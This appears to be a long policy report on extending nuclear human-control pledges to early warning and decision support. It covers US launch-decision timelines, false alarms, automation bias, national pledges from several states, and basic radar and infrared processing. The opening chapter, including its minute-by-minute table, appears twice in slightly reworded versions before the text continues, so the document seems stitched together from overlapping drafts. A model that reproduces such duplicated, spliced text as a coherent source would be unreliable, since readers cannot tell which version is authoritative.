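# Proposals to extend nuclear human-control commitments to early warning and decision support

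## How a nuclear warning becomes a decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people a state uses to detect an attack and direct its nuclear forces. In the United States, it includes about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists its official functions as situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction (sending orders to the forces) and force management (keeping them trained, supplied and ready).

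Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people will keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but most of these promises cover little of what comes before it. The retired US Air Force general John Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes the decision as the end point of a long process that runs through many interdependent systems. In early warning, satellites and radars detect and track a possible missile or air attack. In threat characterization, people or software work out whether the object or event is, for example, a missile, a space launch, debris or a sensor fault. In attack assessment, commanders tell national leaders whether an attack is under way, how large it is, where it is heading and how confident they are in that judgment. Decision support tools summarize the situation for leaders or propose and compare responses.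 The proposals to extend human-control commitments would apply to this earlier part of the process.

The United States system is the best documented. Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) gives the most detailed public account of its timing. Blair was a former missile launch officer who co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, and he argued for years against keeping missiles ready for prompt launch. Although these views could have biased his figures towards shorter times, the few figures from government-funded sources are close to his.

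### One warning, minute by minute

Blair's scenario is a Russian attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are long-range and launched from land. The two commands that matter most in it are the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint U.S.-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which advises the president on nuclear options and carries out the order.

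| Minutes after launch | Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection | Infrared satellites register the rocket plume and send the data to the warning centers | Nothing yet |
| 4 | First report | Displays show the event | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
| 4–9 | Notification | Networks carry the conference call | Staff notify the president if confidence is medium or high, and call in advisers |
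| 9–10 | Briefing | Networks carry the conference call | The STRATCOM commander describes the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Radar confirmation | Radars track the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the likely impact areas | Warning teams confirm that an attack is under way |
| 10–17 | Deliberation | Networks carry updates | The president decides, with or without further advice |
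| 17–20 | Order | Networks carry the order to the forces | The president gives an identifying code; the Pentagon's war room formats and sends the order |
| 20–27 | Launch | ICBMs leave their silos on a programmed five-minute schedule | Crews check the order, set targets and send the launch signal |
| 27–30 | Impact | | |

The satellites detect the infrared heat of a ballistic missile's exhaust plume during the four to seven minutes its engines burn. The plume shows that a rocket has launched and roughly which way it is going, but not what it carries. Once the engines cut out, ground radars have to find the missile, and they can do so only after it has climbed into their field of view.

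The Department of Defense distinguishes four steps between sensor and commander. Surveillance is the collection and processing of sensor reports. Correlation combines those reports with each other and with intelligence, so that several detections of one missile become one track. In the warning step, staff use automated displays to check whether the information is valid and telephone the sensor sites to confirm it. Assessment is a judgment of how likely it is that an attack is in progress. According to the handbook, it is based on sensor data and on the judgment of a specific official, the NORAD commander, about whether the data are valid.

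Threat characterization takes place in the middle of this sequence. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly declassified 2011 STRATCOM instruction that divides the work into detection and discrimination. Detection means distinguishing a launch from aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means identifying which launches threaten the United States or its interests, using features such as location and direction of travel. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress required and the Institute for Defense Analyses carried out, reports that analysts also weigh the political situation. An unexpected plume means something different in peacetime than during a war.

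A series of conferences follows. *On the Precipice*, Peter L. Hays's 2026 report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes an escalating sequence in which the first conferences assess the warning data, later ones coordinate a response, and the last oversee the sending of orders. Many conferences never reach the president, because the participants conclude that the warning was false. If one does, some of the most senior advisers may not join in time, which Blair notes has happened in both exercises and real events. He adds that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

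Most of the options are prepared in advance. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of war plans. According to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, the president could choose one of these or, if time allowed, ask STRATCOM for an alternative. The president needs nobody's agreement, but must prove their identity to the Pentagon with a card of personal codes, the "biscuit". The order that follows is, according to Blair, half the length of a tweet.

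### How long the president has

The Congressional Research Service estimates that a long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and that missiles from submarines close to the US coast might arrive in half that time. It also reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. Blair's table gives seven minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to establish that the attack is real and to get the US missiles out.

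These figures conflict less than they seem to. On Blair's timeline, the radars report between minute 10 and minute 15, and transmission of the order has to begin at minute 17. A president who waited for the radar reports before deciding would therefore have between two and seven minutes left, and the lower figure is Lewis's. There would not be enough time for this sequence if the missile came from a nearby submarine, because the first warhead would land at minute 15, while the president was still deliberating.

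The deadline exists because of an option called launch under attack, which means launching nuclear weapons after detecting an attack and before the incoming warheads land. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records, show how this option entered the US war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan. A 1975 RAND report in the collection gives about seven minutes as the time from the president's decision to the missiles' reaching high altitude. Terms for the option vary. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a launch after the first detonations and "launch on tactical warning" for a launch before them. Chambers and colleagues avoid both phrases and write "employ before destruction".

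Chambers and colleagues think this deadline rarely binds. Submarines at sea can survive an attack and bombers can leave their bases, so the pressure comes almost entirely from the ICBMs, which cannot leave their silos. They argue that a president would feel it strongly only if a massive strike looked likely to destroy most of the ICBMs. They add that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on prompt launch, and that a president may always wait. They describe the process as a loop between assessing the situation and developing options, with a launch as one possible result and no presumption in its favor. Their study recommends keeping the option of prompt launch, whereas Blair leans against it. Judging by their timelines, Lewis and Blair would probably reply that the procedure still has to work in the worst case, which leaves only a few minutes. On either view, almost everything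 a president knows in those minutes comes from earlier stages of the warning process.

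## How a nuclear warning becomes a decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people a state uses to detect an attack and direct its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that NC3 in the United States comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists its functions as situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction (sending orders to the forces) and force management (keeping them trained, supplied and ready).

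Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people will keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but most of these promises cover little of what comes before that decision. The retired US Air Force general John Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes the decision as the end point of a long process that runs through many interdependent systems. In early warning, satellites and radars detect and track a possible missile or air attack. In threat characterization, people or software work out whether the object or event is, for example, a missile, a space launch, debris or a sensor fault. Attack assessment is the judgment commanders give national leaders about whether an attack is under way, how large it is, where it is heading and how confident they are. Decision support covers the tools that summarize the situation for leaders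 or propose and compare responses. The proposals to extend human-control commitments would apply to these earlier stages.

More is public about the United States system than about any other. The most detailed account of its timing is Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). Blair, a former missile launch officer, co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, and argued for years against keeping missiles ready for prompt launch. His figures are close to the few from government-funded sources, although his views might be expected to bias them towards shorter times.

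### One warning, minute by minute

Blair's scenario is a Russian attack with a flight time of just under half an hour, which means land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The two most important commands in the scenario are the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint U.S.-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which advises the president on nuclear options and carries out the order.

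| Minutes after launch | Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection | Infrared satellites register the rocket plume and send the data to the warning centers | – |
| 4 | First report | Displays show the event | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
| 4–9 | Notification | – | Staff notify the president if confidence is medium or high, and call in advisers |
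| 9–10 | Briefing | – | The STRATCOM commander describes the threat and the options, and makes a recommendation |
| 10–15 | Radar confirmation | Radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the likely impact areas | Warning teams confirm that an attack is under way |
| 10–17 | Deliberation | – | The president decides, with or without further advice |
| 17–20 | Order | Networks carry the order to the forces | The president gives an identifying code; the Pentagon's war room formats and sends the order |
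| 20–27 | Launch | ICBMs leave their silos on a programmed five-minute schedule | Crews check the order, set targets and send the launch signal |
| 27–30 | First Russian warheads land | – | – |

The satellites detect the infrared heat of a ballistic missile's exhaust plume during the four to seven minutes its engines burn. The plume shows that a rocket has left the ground and roughly which way it is going, but not what it carries. Once the engines cut out, ground radars have to find the missile in flight, which they can do only after it has climbed into their field of view.

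The Department of Defense distinguishes four steps between sensor and commander. Surveillance is the collection and processing of sensor reports. Correlation combines those reports with each other and with intelligence, so that several detections of one missile become one track. In the warning step, staff check on automated displays whether the information is valid and confirm it in voice conferences with the sensor sites. Assessment is a judgment of how likely it is that an attack is in progress. For a missile or air attack on North America, this judgment is based on the sensor data and the NORAD commander's own view of whether the data are valid.

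Threat characterization is the middle part of this sequence. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Peter Hayes (2026) examines a partly declassified 2011 STRATCOM instruction that divides the work into detection and discrimination. Detection means distinguishing a launch from aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means identifying which launches threaten the United States or its interests, using features such as location and direction of travel. Analysts also weigh the political situation, according to Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required and the Institute for Defense Analyses carried out. They would interpret an unexpected plume differently in a quiet week than during a war.

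A series of escalating conferences follows. *On the Precipice*, a report by Peter L. Hays (2026) for the Federation of American Scientists (a different author from Hayes), describes the first calls as assessing the warning data, later ones as coordinating a response, and the last as overseeing the sending of orders. Many conferences never reach the president, some because the participants conclude that the warning was false. When one does, Blair notes, senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in exercises and in real events, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

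Most of the options are drawn up in advance. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel called the "football", which reportedly holds a book of war plans. According to the Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority, the president could pick one of these or, if time allowed, ask STRATCOM for an alternative. The president does not need anyone's agreement to order a launch. The president confirms their identity to the Pentagon using a card of personal codes called the "biscuit", then gives an order that Blair says is half the length of a tweet.

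### How long the president has

The Congressional Research Service estimates that a long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine close to the US coast perhaps half as long. It reports that some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. Blair estimates seven minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm that the attack is real and to launch US missiles.

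These figures conflict less than they seem to. On Blair's timeline, the radars report between about minute 10 and minute 15, and the president has to give the order at minute 17. A president who waited for the radar reports would have two to seven minutes left to decide, and Lewis's answer is two. There would not be time for this sequence if the missile came from a nearby submarine, because the first warhead would land at minute 15, while the president was still deliberating.

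The deadline exists because of an option called launch under attack, which means launching nuclear weapons after detecting an attack and before the incoming warheads land. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records, has collected documents that trace how this option entered the US war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan. One of them, a 1975 RAND report, put the time from the president's decision to the missiles' reaching high altitude at about seven minutes. Writers use different terms for these options. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a launch after the first detonations and calls the earlier launch "launch on tactical warning". Chambers and colleagues avoid both phrases and write "employ before destruction".

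Analysts disagree about how much the deadline constrains a president. Chambers and colleagues think it rarely does. Submarines at sea can survive an attack and bombers can leave their bases, so the pressure to launch quickly comes mostly from the ICBMs, which cannot leave their silos. Even with ICBMs, they argue, a president would feel strong pressure only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed. They add that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on prompt launch, and that a president may always wait. They describe a process that moves back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, with no presumption in favor of launch. Their study recommends keeping the option of prompt launch, while Blair leans the other way. His timeline and Lewis's describe the worst case, in which only a few minutes remain. On either view, almost everything a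 president knows in those minutes comes from earlier stages of the process.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can report an attack when there is none (a false positive), or miss or dismiss a real one (a false negative). As an example of a false negative, Blair says that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the US coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets.

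Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. According to Hayes, STRATCOM's instruction treats the balance as adjustable but states that anomalous reports are always possible. Where to set the balance depends on the consequences of a mistake. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, US commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because taking shelter unnecessarily does little harm. For an attack on the United States itself, they want warning that is as close to error-free as possible.

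The main protection against false positives is dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of sensor raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand and misses one real attack in a hundred. If their faults are independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same night only once in a million nights. But a rule that requires both to detect an attack will also miss about two attacks in a hundred instead of one.

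Multiplying the probabilities of a fault in each sensor is valid only if the faults are independent. They aren't independent if the fault is in a computer that handles data from both sensors, as when a faulty chip made US displays show a Soviet attack in 1980. Voice conferences with the sensor sites guard against such faults because they bypass the computer.

It is also unclear how early the two-sensor rule applies. Chambers and colleagues write that a signal must meet it before assessors treat the threat as viable. On Blair's timeline, though, the president hears about the threat and the options a little before any radar data are available. Both can be right if satellite data are enough to start the conference but radar data are needed to settle the assessment. Hays's statement that indications from the current infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president is consistent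 with this.

Chambers and colleagues consider a massive launch on a false alarm extremely unlikely, and they note that no past false warning got as far as a presidential decision. They worry more about a real conflict in which leaders know that something has happened but misread what it was or what the adversary meant by it. Such a mistake is an error of characterization or assessment, not strictly a false positive or a false negative, and a second sensor may not help prevent it.

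### Where people come in

Hays traces automation in this chain to the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defense network used large computers to process radar data. The first missile-warning radars relied on automatic signal processing to filter clutter that operators could not have sorted unaided, and by the 1970s infrared satellites used software to tell missile plumes from their background. So when a warning team makes its first report at minute 4, software has already filtered out whatever it classed as noise. People still make the confidence report, the assessment, the recommendation and the choice, and they carry out the launch.

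Such arrangements are usually described by where a person stands in relation to a machine. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With humans out of the loop, it acts and nobody can approve or stop it. A US launch has humans in the loop, since it needs a president and several crews. A warning system is harder to classify because it reports rather than acts. Its satellites send alerts without anyone's approval, and nobody would want to require it, but those alerts shape everything that people later approve.

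Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, becomes a concern here. Shanahan expects it to be worst under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress. The warning teams Blair describes have about three minutes between the satellite's detection and their first report. In that time, a person can hold a formal veto but have little except the display on which to base a decision.

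Decision support adds another layer of the same kind. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes it as the stage that merges warning data, intelligence and communications into one picture, which commanders use to compare courses of action. Its output then feeds into the choice of targets, so an early error can affect that choice. According to Chambers and colleagues, a president under the tightest deadline in 2019 would probably still have received the assessment by voice or video call, while the Air Force was leading work on a tool with visual aids.

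The safeguard on adding a new machine to this chain is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks whether a system works as intended. The main US infrared warning satellites have passed a formal nuclear certification. Hays points out that newer networks of many smaller satellites, which may also contribute data, have not passed one, and he asks how much weight their reports should get.

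### Other nuclear-armed states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the P5): China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia's system most resembles the American one. Saltini and colleagues describe both as vast Cold War networks that link hundreds of sites and vehicles under a single decision-maker. China's system is much simpler, and they expect it to adopt new technology quickly because it has little old hardware to accommodate.

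Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China's posture of striking back on early warning probably lacks dual phenomenology, the confirmation of an attack by two independent types of sensor. This difference would matter more for false alarms. They expect Beijing to look for technical remedies because procedural safeguards would slow the response, but they think an automated retaliation system is unlikely. These are outsiders' inferences about a secret system.

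Britain and France have no missiles in silos, so they face little pressure to launch before an attack destroys their missiles. The British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell submarine captains what to do if all communication fails. Britain hosts one of the American warning radars, at Fylingdales, and receives US warning data. Far less is public about how France would assess an attack.

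Even the public record on the American system has large gaps. The US government classifies its rules for certifying NC3 systems. The STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analyzed came out in redacted form in 2018 after a freedom-of-information request, and he warns that newer procedures may have replaced parts of it.

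## What states have promised, and how far upstream it reaches

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control over nuclear weapons or over decisions to use them. The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, collects the statements of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Pakistan in its factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

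The statements differ in how far they cover the steps leading up to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Some cover only the decision itself, and a US law covers carrying it out. The broadest statements also cover "informing" the decision, so their scope depends largely on what that word includes.

### Pledges that reach the information behind a decision

France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. They did so in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that year's NPT Review Conference, the periodic meeting at which members assess how the treaty is working. Executing a decision means sending the order and carrying it out. Informing a decision ordinarily includes everything that tells a leader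 what is happening, so the promise appears to cover the work of warning teams.

The working paper does not mention artificial intelligence. The three governments describe the pledge as consistent with long-standing policy and list it near a promise to keep procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis. They seem to have been describing existing practice rather than limiting a new technology.

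They also offered the list as material the conference might endorse, but the conference reached no agreement. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without a consensus outcome.

The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (October 2022) repeated the pledge in slightly different words. It promises a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The earlier pledge did not explicitly mention ending nuclear use.

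The sentence closes a paragraph on preventing mistaken, accidental or unauthorized launches. Earlier in that paragraph, the Department says it is highly confident that its sensors will ensure that potential attacks are "detected and characterized". This makes it easier to read "informing" as including warning. But it does not settle who must characterize an attack, because the Department attributes that task to the sensors and mentions people only afterwards.

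In September 2024, a summit in Seoul on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) produced *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, usually called the Blueprint for Action, which includes the three governments' wording almost unchanged. More than 60 countries endorsed it, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the Blueprint is not legally binding and that China did not sign it. The Arms Control Association names four nuclear-armed states among the endorsers: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan.

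### Pledges limited to the decision or its execution

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It is the only commitment on this subject that the two countries have made together, and it appears in each government's summary of the meeting, not in a signed agreement. The wording is close to a 2021 recommendation by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which wanted states to affirm that only human beings can authorize nuclear use. A system could detect, classify and assess an attack and recommend a response without contradicting the statement, provided that a person made the final choice.

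Britain's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 promised "human political control of our nuclear weapons", regardless of any use of AI in the country's strategic systems. The pledge therefore allows for AI in those systems and covers only political control of the weapons.

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Such decisions could include raising the alert level or moving warheads, so India's wording may be a little broader than that of the Biden–Xi statement. It does not cover the information behind the decisions.

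Pakistan, in a comment to the United Nations, supported "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. The Blueprint, which Pakistan has endorsed, reaches further upstream than that comment. Russia objects to using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition.

The US Congress addressed a different part of the process, the execution of a launch decision. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets defense policy, states a policy that AI should not compromise, among other things, the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This means a person must act for a launch to happen, rather than merely not stop it. Execution starts once the president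 has chosen, so the principle does not cover the warning and assessment that led to the choice. The section has the advantage of being law, but it only sets out what "should" not happen, which leaves the executive a lot of room.

The Russian and Chinese statements are harder to place on this scale. According to an unofficial translation of its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia stated that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" and that the country's highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight. The English version quoted in Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter on nuclear policy, uses the stronger phrase "strict control". Russia also stated in the report that the president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons.

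"The field of nuclear weapons" could include the whole warning system or only the weapons and the orders sent to them. The newsletter's author knew of no earlier Russian statement of this kind and found it encouraging. Russia had come close in December 2024, when it told the United Nations that it considered human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", but it was referring to weapons in general.

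China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and for keeping "all relevant weapons systems" under human control to prevent unauthorized actions. Radars and programs that classify launches are not usually considered weapons systems. The stated purpose is also narrow, because a launch that a leader orders on the basis of a false warning is still authorized.

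### Whether the United States narrowed its pledge in 2026

In its national report, released in May 2026, the Trump administration promised to retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The report omits the words "all actions critical to", which came before "informing" in the 2022 wording.

The 2026 wording could be narrower than the 2022 wording. The 2022 wording applies to each critical action, so if classifying a plume is one, a person has to be in the loop for it. The 2026 wording applies to informing as a whole, so an official could argue that the government keeps its promise whenever a person takes part somewhere, for example when the NORAD commander vouches for the final assessment.

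Dropping "critical" can also be read as extending the promise to every action that informs a decision, since the word had let the government treat some of those actions as too minor to need a person. But that reading would include every automatic alert from a satellite, and the drafters probably did not mean to require human approval for those.

There are some signs that the drafters intended no change. They wrote "retain", and both versions contain the phrase "in all cases", so they probably worked from the 2022 sentence. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation of existing policy. On balance, the 2026 wording is less precise, and a critic would find it harder to show that the government had broken it, but it does not prove that the policy has changed.

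The pledge still includes "informing", a word missing from both the Biden–Xi statement and the quoted principle in section 1638, so the broader US position has outlasted a change of administration. The 2026 sentence may also stand for some time. *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports the Pentagon policy chief's position that there will be no new review.

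### The sentence missing from the Political Declaration

In 2023 the US State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines that other governments could join. Kimball quotes a sentence from the original draft under which governments "should maintain human control and involvement" for the same critical actions as in the 2022 working paper. The published version omits it. Had the sentence stayed, the formula would have appeared in an AI document more than a year before the Blueprint.

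Kimball does not say why the sentence was removed. States without nuclear weapons may have worried that it would legitimize nuclear use by humans. A government that signs a text about how to make "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use may appear to accept that such decisions can be legitimate as long as a person makes them. That is a large concession for a government that rejects nuclear weapons altogether. Some governments may also have seen no point in signing a rule that could apply only to a few other states.

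These explanations are inferences, but the Blueprint offers some support for the one about legitimacy. Its version of the sentence adds "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which lets a state endorse human control without endorsing the weapons. The addition would have had little purpose if nobody had worried that the sentence implied acceptance of nuclear weapons.

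States without nuclear weapons do not seem to object to the principle itself. Strategic Simplicity notes that the Non-Aligned Movement, the New Agenda Coalition (a group of states that press for disarmament) and Brazil all called for commitments of this kind in their papers for the 2026 conference. Mexico also sponsored General Assembly resolution 80/23 on the subject, which passed despite opposition from the nuclear-weapon states. A pledge that reaches further upstream would probably need a clause like the Blueprint's to attract wide support.

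### The argument that there is a gap

The argument for extending the pledges has three premises.

Leaders decide based on what they are told. This is the least controversial of the three premises, since a president who receives a warning has no independent way to check it. The United States, Britain and France implicitly accept this premise when they promise their leaders time to gather information.

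Machines increasingly shape what leaders are told. This is true of the software that has long filtered sensor data, but the evidence on newer AI is less specific. Kimball quotes the STRATCOM commander telling Congress in March 2026 that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to analyze and interpret large streams of data. The statement does not show that AI classifies launches, because the command has many other tasks, including planning and maintenance.

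Kimball also reports that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. If it does, an AI tool that the military adopted for conventional operations could contribute to the information used in a nuclear decision, even though no one had treated it as a nuclear system.

The pledges do not specify which of the actions that inform a nuclear decision must stay under human control, and none of them defines "critical", "informing" or "involvement". *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, observes that governance of AI in nuclear weapons has centered on keeping a human in the loop. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that states have yet to define which specific actions must remain under human oversight.

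As of July 2026, the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to put the principle into practice, according to the Arms Control Association. In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable.

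If the premises are true, a state could keep its promises and still let software judge whether an attack is under way. Suppose software classifies a plume as a missile attack and labels the result "high confidence". An officer reads the result to the warning conference without looking at the sensor data, and everything else happens as Blair describes. The table compares this case with each commitment.

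| Commitment | What people must control | Does the case break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No. The president still decides |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | No. People still carry out the order |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | The weapons, politically | No. The strategy allows for AI in strategic systems |
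| Indian statement, 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons | No. Leaders still decide |
| Pakistani comment to the UN | Decisions on use, "meaningfully" | Unclear. Control might not be meaningful if nobody has checked the warning |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Relevant weapons systems | Probably not. The software is not a weapon |
| Russian report, 2026 | A "decisive role" in the nuclear field | Unclear. The role could be decisive overall but not at this step |
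| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022; REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Unclear. It depends on whether classifying is "critical" and reading aloud is "involvement" |
| US Department of Defense, 2022 | The same actions, with a human "in the loop" | Unclear. The officer is arguably in the loop |
| US report, 2026 | Informing and executing decisions | Probably not. People take part in informing the president |

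The case does not clearly break any of the commitments, though states may hold themselves to stricter rules than they have pledged. The classified US rules for certifying NC3 systems, for example, may already forbid such an arrangement. But other governments cannot read those rules, so the rules do not reassure them, and they cannot object if the United States changes them.

The commitments of the United States, Britain and France already largely cover early warning, because they include the word "informing". It would be strange not to count the warning teams' report as an action critical to informing the president. Russia, China and India have not adopted the word, so this argument does not apply to them.

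Even for the three Western states, the word leaves open how much a person has to do. The Arms Control Association takes its definition of "in the loop" from a 2012 Pentagon definition for weapons, under which a person selects the specific targets and authorizes the attack on them. Warning software does not select or attack anything, so it is not obvious what a person would have to authorize, whether it is the alert, the classification, the confidence level, or only the report that goes to the president. The Western states therefore need to define a word they already use, while the others would first have to accept that their commitments extend to information at all.

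Another objection is that no leader would defer to a machine about nuclear war, so the earlier steps need no rule. There is some evidence for this. Chambers and colleagues noted that no past false warning reached the point of a presidential decision, and the US Department of Defense expects that there would be time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios.

But leaders can depend on a machine without choosing to or knowing that they do. In the case above, the president hears a commander's assessment, the commander relies on the conference, and the conference relies on an officer who relied on the software. Automation bias would occur several levels below the president. Shanahan, whom Kimball quotes, warns that using AI to combine many data sources could create "false confidence" in the picture that leaders see.

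Past false alarms are also weaker evidence than they seem, because rejecting them often depended on people being able to check the warning another way, such as by calling the radar site. None of the pledges protects that ability.

People make mistakes too, and Kimball mentions the danger of irrational behavior by the few people who can order a launch. But people can be a useful check on software without being more accurate than it, because their errors are mostly independent of its errors, as with a second kind of sensor. An officer who examines the data can catch some of the software's errors. Having a human in the loop does not provide this check if that person only reads out the software's result.

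### Four tests for a proposal

A proposal to close the gap could fail in several different ways, so it helps to put the same four questions to each one.

- **Is its wording clear?** Officials from different states who looked at the same case should reach the same answer about whether it complies. The officer who reads out the software's result is a useful case to try. "The decision to use nuclear weapons" does well on this test, and "all actions critical to informing" does badly.
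- **Is it workable at home?** A state has to be able to follow the rule in the minutes available, with staff and systems it has or could realistically acquire, and without becoming much more likely to miss a real attack. A rule that required a person to approve every satellite alert would fail.
- **Can others check it?** Another government should be able to get some evidence that the state is following the rule, without learning anything that would help it to attack or deceive the warning system. This is much harder for software than for weapons. Kimball argues that states could verify a freeze on missile launchers remotely with their own intelligence, but a satellite photograph does not show who or what classified a launch.
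- **Is it acceptable to the states that matter?** The United States, Russia and China matter most. Kimball puts the United States and Russia at just under 800 strategic launchers each and China at an estimated 550, including unfilled silos, against about 96 for Britain and France together. A proposal need not win over all three at once, but it should give each of them a reason to accept it while the others remain rivals. India and Pakistan matter too, especially for any rule meant to apply to all nuclear-armed states.

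## Where sensor processing ends and machine judgment begins

A rule about AI in nuclear warning has to specify which software it covers. This is difficult because computers have processed warning data since the 1950s, and some of the older programs already sort events into threats and non-threats. The rule has to permit the software that warning teams depend on today without also permitting a state to replace it with something much harder to check.

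### How the older processing works

The early warning programs tracked aircraft, filtered radar clutter and recognized rocket plumes. Hays regards the plume software, which the Defense Support Program satellites used in the 1970s, as a precursor of modern pattern recognition.

Much about these programs is still secret, but textbook methods for the same task have three main steps: detection, tracking and matching.

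A sensor always registers some energy from sunlight, the atmosphere and its own electronics. The detection step compares each reading with a threshold and discards everything below it. Suppose an infrared sensor takes a million readings per scan and its noise follows a normal distribution. With the threshold at four standard deviations above the average noise, about 32 readings per scan will pass by chance. At five standard deviations, about one reading will pass by chance every three or four scans. But a faint plume whose true brightness is five standard deviations above the average would pass the lower threshold 84 percent of the time and the higher one only half the time. An engineer has to choose how to balance false detections against missed plumes, and anyone who reads the code can see that choice.

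The tracking step links detections into a path. A tracking filter predicts where an object should be at the next reading, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and settles on a value in between. In the most common method, the Kalman filter, the calculation is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the measurement. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Suppose the filter predicts an altitude of 100 km with a standard deviation of 3 km, and the radar measures 104 km with a standard deviation of 1 km. K is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9, and the new estimate is 103.6 km. The estimate is close to the radar's figure because the radar is more precise than the prediction. With a good track, the software can calculate where and when the object will land.

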